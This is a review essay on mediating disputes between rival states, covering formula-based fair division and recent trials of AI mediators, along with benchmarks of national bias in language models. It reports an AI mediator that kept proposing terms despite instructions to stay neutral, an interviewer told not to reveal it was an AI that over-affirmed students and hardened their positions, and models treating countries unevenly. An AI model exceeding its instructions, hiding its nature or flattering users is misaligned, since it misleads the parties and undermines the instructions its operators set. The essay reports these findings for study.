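They settled every question by consensus except where to put the institute, which they decided by vote. An institute can go to only one city, so a drafter couldn't propose a compromise between the candidates. Two rival states can't settle such a question by majority vote. If A and B both want to host the inspectorate, they would need a coin toss or a trade.

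#### Agreeing on words that nobody understands

Raiffa says the founders used what he calls "creative obfuscation" at several points. They argued for a long time about the institute's name, because words such as "cybernetics" meant different things in the East and the West. They finally accepted his suggestion of "applied systems analysis" because nobody already had an idea of what it meant. They also replaced "advanced societies" with the vaguer "modern societies", but a French legal specialist asked what a modern society was, and the question held up the charter for three months.

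Carter did something similar with Resolution 242 and the letter on Jerusalem. Wright thinks careful language was the key to peace between Egypt and Israel, but that vague phrases about the Palestinians gave Begin escape clauses, which he used.

A drafting procedure can produce a deliberately vague clause, since each side only has to find it acceptable. A mediator that computes the agreement by formula would struggle to do this, because it has to ask each state what a clause is worth, and each would score its own reading. If state A reads a vague promise on inspectors as full access and state B reads it as a formality, both would give it a high score, so the formula would favour vagueness wherever the two states disagreed most. The mediator could refuse to consider any clause that the two sides read differently. That would be more honest, but it would also rule out wording that real negotiators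 have relied on to reach agreement.

### Models that computed the facts

Governments have been fairly willing to accept a computer's estimate of what a proposal would do. In the Law of the Sea talks, India proposed, on behalf of developing countries, that companies pay $60 million in advance for each seabed mining site. The United States wanted no advance fee. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of the costs and profits of a seabed mine, and delegates began testing proposals with it. Fisher and Ury say in *Getting to Yes* that the Indian representative concluded from the model that such a large payment, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. The Americans learned from it that some fee was affordable, and both sides changed their positions.

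Raiffa calls the model instrumental in resolving the dispute. James Sebenius, who had served in the American delegation, called his 1981 article about the episode "The Computer as Mediator". The model was a mediator only in a loose sense, because it chose no terms and the negotiators still had to agree on the payments. It seems to have gained its reputation for impartiality because its results contradicted both sides. A delegation that doubted a result could also change the assumptions and run the model again.

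Governments had accepted the facts behind the seabed mining payments, but markets and politics then changed. In 1994, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, they adopted an agreement that set aside most of the detailed financial terms.

IIASA's acid rain model, RAINS, came closer to computing the terms. It calculated how sulphur from each European country's power stations and factories spread across the continent, and how much it would cost to cut those emissions. For a 1994 sulphur treaty, the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between existing sulphur fallout and the level ecosystems could tolerate. RAINS then calculated the cheapest way to do this, which required much larger cuts from some countries than from others.

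Governments bargained from the computed cuts, and several agreed to smaller cuts or to the same cuts at a later date. Britain promised to halve its 1980 emissions by 2000 and to reach an 80% cut only by 2010. Raiffa emphasises that IIASA kept its distance from the negotiations. Its founders feared the institute wouldn't survive if one member thought its analysis was helping another.

### Formulas that set the terms

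States have been more reluctant to let a formula decide what each of them gets. The European Union provides an example that involves no secret information. Its treaties require small countries to have more seats in the European Parliament per inhabitant than large ones, but don't say how many more. In 2011, at the request of the Parliament's constitutional committee, a group of mathematicians meeting in Cambridge proposed a rule called the Cambridge Compromise. Each country would get five seats plus its population divided by a common number, rounded up, to a maximum of 96. That number would be chosen so that the seats added up to the size of the Parliament.

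Part of the trouble was that anyone with a list of populations could check the result. Every government could see how many seats it would lose, and several medium-sized countries would have lost quite a few. For the 2014 election, politicians instead worked out a distribution by hand in which no country lost more than one seat, except Germany, which lost three because of the treaty's maximum. They also negotiated the numbers for the next two elections. The rule's even-handedness didn't outweigh the losses that governments could see in advance.

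#### Adjusted winner in the South China Sea

In Sisk's collection, Brams reports applying the adjusted winner method hypothetically to three international disputes. For the 1977 Panama Canal treaty, people playing the negotiators had divided the points among ten issues. For Camp David, Brams and a co-author identified six issues and assigned the points themselves. In both cases the method would have given each side 66 points, and the terms resembled the real settlement. Brams suggests that the method might have saved a year or more.

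That claim is hard to test because the Camp David points came partly from participants' memoirs, written after everyone knew what each side had given up. Points assigned that way will tend to reproduce the real settlement, whether or not the method would have worked at the time.

The third dispute was over the Spratly Islands, more than 230 small islands and reefs in the South China Sea. Brams and David Denoon divided them into five zones and treated the dispute as one between China and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They didn't know what either side wanted most, so they tried several possibilities. The table shows adjusted winner applied to their three guesses about China's aim. In each case, ASEAN wants the oil-rich zones and good relations, and puts 40 points on the South, 40 on the Southwest and 20 on the East.

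| China's main aim | China gets | ASEAN gets | Points to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political cooperation | North Central, South Central, East | South, Southwest | 80 |
| Military bases | North Central, 7/8 of Southwest | East, South, 1/8 of Southwest | 65 |
| Oil and gas | North Central, 8/9 of Southwest | East, South, 1/9 of Southwest | 64.4 |

The Southwest, which the two researchers thought had the most promising oil and gas, goes entirely to ASEAN or almost entirely to China, depending on a guess about China's priorities. Only China could replace that guess with its own points, and doing so would show its neighbours whether it wanted bases or oil. In the last two rows, neither side puts any points on South Central, so the method doesn't determine who should get it.

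The set-up also leaves out Taiwan, which claims the islands too, and treats four ASEAN claimants as one. Brams calls this a realistic first step, but someone would have to divide ASEAN's share among its members, whose claims overlap. Brams wrote in 1999 that he knew of no practical fair-division scheme that anyone had applied to a two-sided dispute of this kind, and no government appears to have used adjusted winner in one since.

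#### Formulas that states wrote themselves

States have accepted some formulas, including in the Law of the Sea convention. Under one, a coastal state can claim seabed beyond 200 nautical miles based on sediment thickness and distance from the foot of the continental slope, and a commission of scientists reviews the data. The countries with wide shelves, which Beesley calls the "margineers", won this rule in bargaining and agreed in return to share some of the revenue from the outer shelf.

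Other formulas did less well. Canada, representing land-based producers, and the United States, representing would-be seabed miners, worked out the first part of a formula to limit nickel production from the seabed. A year after the vote, Beesley said that many people had already disowned the formula, and the 1994 agreement dropped the limits. On boundaries between neighbours, some states wanted a line equidistant from both coasts, and others wanted "equitable principles". The convention uses the equidistant line as the default for the territorial sea, the strip of water nearest the coast. For the much larger areas beyond it, the states agreed only that the result should be equitable.

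The successful formulas use inputs that both sides can measure, such as the position of a coast. They were also part of a package the states had negotiated, so a state that lost on one formula could win something elsewhere. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have neither advantage. Their inputs are each government's private priorities, and they are meant to settle the whole package at once, which leaves nothing to compensate the loser.

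Nash's symmetry condition also conflicts with how large states see themselves. Friedheim observes that representatives of major states believe their votes count in proportion to their importance, despite the rule of one state, one vote. Two rivals of similar strength might accept the condition, but a great power facing a small one would probably call the formula biased for ignoring the difference in size.

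### Whether fair talks or fair terms last longer

A state that accepts a mediator and signs its text may not keep the agreement for long. Daniel Druckman and Cecilia Albin (2011) studied sixteen peace agreements from the early 1990s to see whether just terms helped them last. They rated how central the principles of equality, proportionality, compensation and need were to the terms of each agreement, and how well the agreement held over five years. Difficult conflicts usually produced fragile agreements, but this was less true when justice was central to the terms. Equality accounted for most of the difference.

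In a follow-up paper in 2012, they also rated the fairness of the talks on principles such as openness, fair representation and voluntary agreement. Fair talks tended to produce equal terms, which tended to last. Once they accounted for equal terms, the fairness of the talks had little further association with how long agreements lasted. Lynn Wagner and Druckman (2017) examined fifty agreements that ended civil wars and again found that fairer talks went with a more durable peace.

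Most of this evidence comes from civil wars, and none of it is experimental, so a little existing trust between the sides may explain both the fairer talks and the kept promises. But if the pattern holds for rival states, a fair procedure helps mainly because it tends to lead to equal terms, so a mediator that only runs the procedure still has to consider what terms its drafts lead to.

It is less clear what equal terms would mean for A and B. Druckman and Albin judged equality from the agreements, which list issues, not points. In the two-issue example, someone reading the treaties would see an even split of access and the ceiling as the most equal one. They would need to know both states' private scores to see that the treaty that scores (66.7, 66.7) is also equal, and better for both.

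## How AI mediators have done in trials

To offer A and B the treaty worth (66.7,66.7), an AI mediator would have to find out what each side values and turn that into terms both would sign. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of this job, but the negotiators were members of the public, students and other AI systems, and the disputes were much smaller than those a treaty settles.

### The Habermas Machine

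The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It helps a small group of people who disagree write a statement they can all support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom built the system, explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

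1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on rankings from earlier participants, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes, runs a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading candidates.
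5. People rank these statements and criticise the winner, and the system goes through the same steps again with the criticism added.

This is a mixture of the two designs. The criticism and revision resemble the single negotiating text, but a formula picks each draft.

In the 2024 trials, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, where 50% would mean no preference. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The round of criticism raised approval further, and the groups ended less divided than they began.

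The researchers also removed parts of the machine to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people liked. So a rule for choosing among drafts seems to help even when the model writes good drafts.

The machine uses how people rank the statements, not how strongly they feel about them. An earlier version added up how much each person would like a statement. Tessler and colleagues now think this relies on a questionable comparison of different people's enthusiasm and may reward people who exaggerate. Nash's scale invariance addresses the same problem.

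However, an election doesn't settle much when there are only two voters. Suppose the candidates are treaties worth (50,50), (60,80), (66.7,66.7) and (75,50) to the two states. Both states prefer (60,80) to (50,50), so (50,50) loses. They rank the other three in opposite orders, so every vote between two of those is a tie. The machine would rule out (50,50), but the tie-breaking rule would choose among the rest.

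The machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers when it worked from people's opening opinions, but gave minority views extra weight after people criticised its draft. This may be because people who disliked a draft wrote more about it. If so, a state might be able to move a draft towards its own position by writing longer complaints.

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. This objection matters less to two states, because they need a text to sign. But a system that picks whatever both sides will probably approve could favour vague clauses, as a formula would.

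Participants in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read, write and come back. To save them time, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a mediator on disputes that turn nasty. They recruited 164 Americans online to play a seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The language model GPT-4o always played the customer. The two sides argue about a refund, the bad review each has posted about the other, and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they had said they wanted.

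Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The 50 human mediators were online workers with no professional training. The AI mediator was a pair of GPT-5 models, one to decide when to step in and one to write the message. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points.

The talks ended without a deal in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Differences this large would arise by chance about half the time, so the trial doesn't show that the AI helped people reach agreement. The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI intervened, which didn't happen reliably with human mediators. That result depends on another language model's emotion labels, which matched human ratings moderately well for anger and not at all for fear.

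The AI also seemed to do better than the human mediators at finding joint gains when the two sides had different priorities, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch scored every failed negotiation as zero points for both sides, so the measure doesn't separate reaching more deals from reaching better ones.

The mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. A typical human mediator told the parties that they would both have to compromise, while the AI would suggest, for example, that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund, pay for the shipping and update the review. It was instructed to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, as a procedural mediator would. It kept proposing terms anyway,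 though no published rule determined them.

#### What a formula would have proposed

The mediators in this trial had all the numbers that a formula mediator needs. On average, the sellers put about 39 points on avoiding a refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping their own review up and 15 on receiving an apology. The buyer put 57 on a refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. Walking away was worth nothing to either side.

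For a seller with these average points, the Nash solution is a full refund, an apology from each side, and removal of the buyer's review but not the seller's. The buyer gets 70 points and the seller about 61. A computer could find this by checking every combination. Hale and Gratch did not test a mediator that did this, and none of the other trials described here compared a computed proposal with a facilitated process. Another group of sellers given only the computed package would have been a useful comparison.

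The sellers also restated their preferences after the dispute, and the new rankings matched the old ones only moderately (an average correlation of 0.58). They were playing a role for a few minutes, so some of the mismatch is probably due to carelessness. But people also learn what they want by negotiating, and a formula based on their initial scores would miss that.

### Private interviews before the talks

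Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' points, whereas a real mediator has to find out what each side wants. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system for that stage. One part interviews a single person for eight to ten minutes, another estimates the person's priorities, and a third checks each reply before the person sees it. The system then writes a report for the human mediator. It is not allowed to suggest outcomes and has no information about what the other parties want, so it is procedural, although a formula for computing an agreement would need estimates like the ones it makes.

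In a first study, 38 students prepared to negotiate with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator and 18 to professional mediators. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

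However, the printed averages don't fit those group sizes. If 20 people each answer one question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. All the study's averages fit groups of 15 and 11, so the analysis may have left some students out. The system also had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked, so the trust scores may not measure trust in a mediator that people knew was an AI.

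The AI interview may have made the students more stubborn. The AI affirmed what they said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals did. Students rated the issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on average), while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36). The effect and the sample are both small, but the effect would matter for a mediator that computes the agreement by formula, because the interview would change the scores it was supposed to record.

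Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and affirm less, and tested it on 22 more students. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but this time the increase could easily have been due to chance. They don't report whether the new version made students more flexible.

### Negotiators that are language models

Testing a mediator on simulated people costs less than testing it on real ones. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's training materials, with a language model playing every party. The researchers gave each party a ranking of the options on each topic, and either told the parties to be accommodating, avoid conflict or compete, or gave them no negotiating style. They tested two mediators. One had simple instructions, and the other looked for problems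 such as misunderstandings and anger before choosing how to respond. Neither had a target agreement, so both were procedural.

Another language model scored how far the parties agreed at the start and end of each conversation. The table shows the increase in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator that diagnosed problems |
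|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The diagnosing mediator outperformed the simple one most when the parties competed, which is probably the closest case to rival states. But its gain over no mediator was nearly 4 points both when the parties competed and when they were accommodating. Both mediators did worse than no mediator when the parties were avoiding conflict, perhaps because the mediators interrupted an agreement that was forming anyway. Liu and colleagues also had a model grade each intervention, and found practically no correlation between the grade and whether agreement grew faster afterwards. Two states choosing a mediator by its messages might therefore learn little about whether it works.

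Simulations like these can show when a mediator speaks and how its habits change with the parties' behaviour, over far more conversations than human volunteers would complete. They can't show whether a government would accept a proposal, because the simulated parties had no ministers or voters to answer to, and they moved towards agreement even when they were told to compete and had no mediator. The score also measures agreement, not its value, so two parties who happily settled on (50,50) could score as well as two who found (60,80).

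*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, built from 972 real cases in Chinese books on mediation, mostly disputes between neighbours, relatives, or workers and employers. The mediators in these cases push the parties by appealing to law and morality, asking a party's friends to help, or telling a couple not to dwell on who is right. The benchmark uses a different standard for good mediation, measuring how far a mediator moves each party through stages towards accepting a settlement. A mediator trained to do well on it would have no formula for computing the agreement, but it wouldn't be even-handed in the way a procedural mediator is meant to be, because it would choose tactics to change people's minds.

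### How evenly language models treat countries

None of the disputes in the trials so far gave the AI a reason to favor one party because of its nationality. Researchers have measured national bias separately, by asking models about foreign policy.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested models on hypothetical crises and found that they often recommended less escalation and intervention to countries like China and Russia than to the United States and United Kingdom. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B gave markedly more escalatory recommendations than the other models. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and found that the models favoured particular countries' versions. Simple instructions to be unbiased had little effect.

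These tests lack a standard for what an unbiased answer would be. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) used real UN Security Council votes as the standard. They asked four models to vote on 66 failed draft resolutions as each of the five permanent members. A country's score rises by one point when the model supports a draft that the country opposed, and falls by one point when the model opposes a draft that the country supported. Mistakes involving abstentions count half.

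| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 22B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |

All four models, including Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the three Western members look more cooperative than they had been, so a state can't assume that a model from its own country will favor it. Only GPT-4o mini made China and Russia look far more obstructive than their records show.

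Choi and colleagues also told the models, falsely, that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that passed, and asked which member it was. Over roughly 650 resolutions, Mistral Small named Russia 584 times and Llama 442 times, while GPT-4o mini named the United States most often, 394 times. No model named Britain more than about twice. Choi and colleagues count all these answers as bias, since nobody had voted against. That is too strict, because Russia comes last on five of the Security Council's eight functions in their own scoring of countries' actual votes. A model with no other information could reasonably guess Russia.

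The models in this study are small or a couple of years old, and newer ones may do better. But a mediator that predicts one state will cooperate and the other will obstruct could treat the same complaint as a bargaining position from the first state and a refusal from the second.

#### The same act by different countries

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a name-swap test on 5,600 pairs of prompts. They wrote scenarios such as an air strike on an apartment building that kills 106 civilians, and asked seven models to classify the act legally, rate its severity or argue for one side. They then swapped the attacker and the victim and asked again. A different model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 on how differently they treated the two countries. The researchers also ran comparison cases with invented countries and pairs without a recent conflict,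 such as France and Germany.

| Model | Developer's home | Rival countries | Comparison cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Europe | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
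| Qwen3.5 122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

Every model treated rivals less evenly than the comparison countries. The scores measure how much the answers differed, but they don't show which country was favored. Much of the difference would have appeared without a swap, because rewording the opening sentence alone changed the answers. Swapping rival countries added 1.24 points beyond that effect, and swapping comparison countries added 0.57.

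The unevenness was greatest in some of the most dangerous disputes. Averaged over the models, it was 5.33 for China and Taiwan and 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine, compared with 2.89 for Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two Qwen models were 1.6 and 2.4 points more uneven when China was involved than when it was not.

Sometimes a model refused to accept the scenario for one country but not for the other. Qwen3.5 122B did this in 22% of the rival pairs. Telling the models to take the stated facts as accurate made the Qwen and MiniMax models treat the two countries more evenly, a more encouraging result than Salnikov and colleagues got with their instructions. A mediator has to accept some facts that its makers might dispute, so it would help if the two states agreed on those facts in writing before the talks.

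### From students to states

The trials of mediators tested them on people who had little to lose and little reason to lie.

| Trial | Who negotiated | What they stood to lose | How the mediator learned what they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Small groups of the public | Nothing, since nobody had to act on the statement | Written opinions and criticism |
| Hale and Gratch | One person and a language model | A bonus of up to $3 | It could see both sides' points |
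| Bergen and Kraus | One student, preparing alone | Nothing, since no talks followed | An interview |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | Nothing | The conversation |

Bergen and Kraus tested whether an AI can learn what an honest person wants, and Hale and Gratch tested what it does with that knowledge. Neither tested what happens when a party deliberately misleads the mediator. A state would have reason to overstate its fallback, but in the jersey dispute everyone's fallback was zero and the mediator didn't have to ask about it. The results therefore provide little evidence about fallbacks, the input that is hardest for a formula mediator to get right.

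The parties in the trials also differed from governments in how they would use AI themselves. Two officials who have spoken publicly about using AI, Singapore's foreign minister and the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev, described tools for their own side. Dmitriev advised having an AI make a draft agreement better reflect Russia's position, which is the opposite of mediation. Delegations will probably bring such tools to talks with an AI mediator, so the jersey dispute, where a language model played the buyer, may be more realistic in this respect than it looks.

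The flaws in these systems are more likely to carry over to states than the successes. An AI interviewer that hardens the position of a student arguing about chores could easily do the same to a delegation instructed not to give way. But a seller's calming down after a polite message is weak evidence that a foreign ministry would.

We also learn little from the trials about whether both sides would see the mediator as neutral. Bergen and Kraus asked about trust, but each student met the mediator without an opponent it might have favoured. Korhonen and colleagues asked their students which side the drafts favoured. In a trial for rival states, researchers would need to give some pairs a computed proposal and others a single negotiating text, then ask both sides which of them it favoured.

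A useful trial would also need participants with a real quarrel. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) describes an experiment with pairs drawn from Hebrew and Arabic speakers. Some pairs had an automated mediator, and others had human mediators who specialised in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind they had. That is a good way to separate the quality of the mediation from people's feelings about machines, but A and B would know that their mediator was an AI and which country its developer came from.
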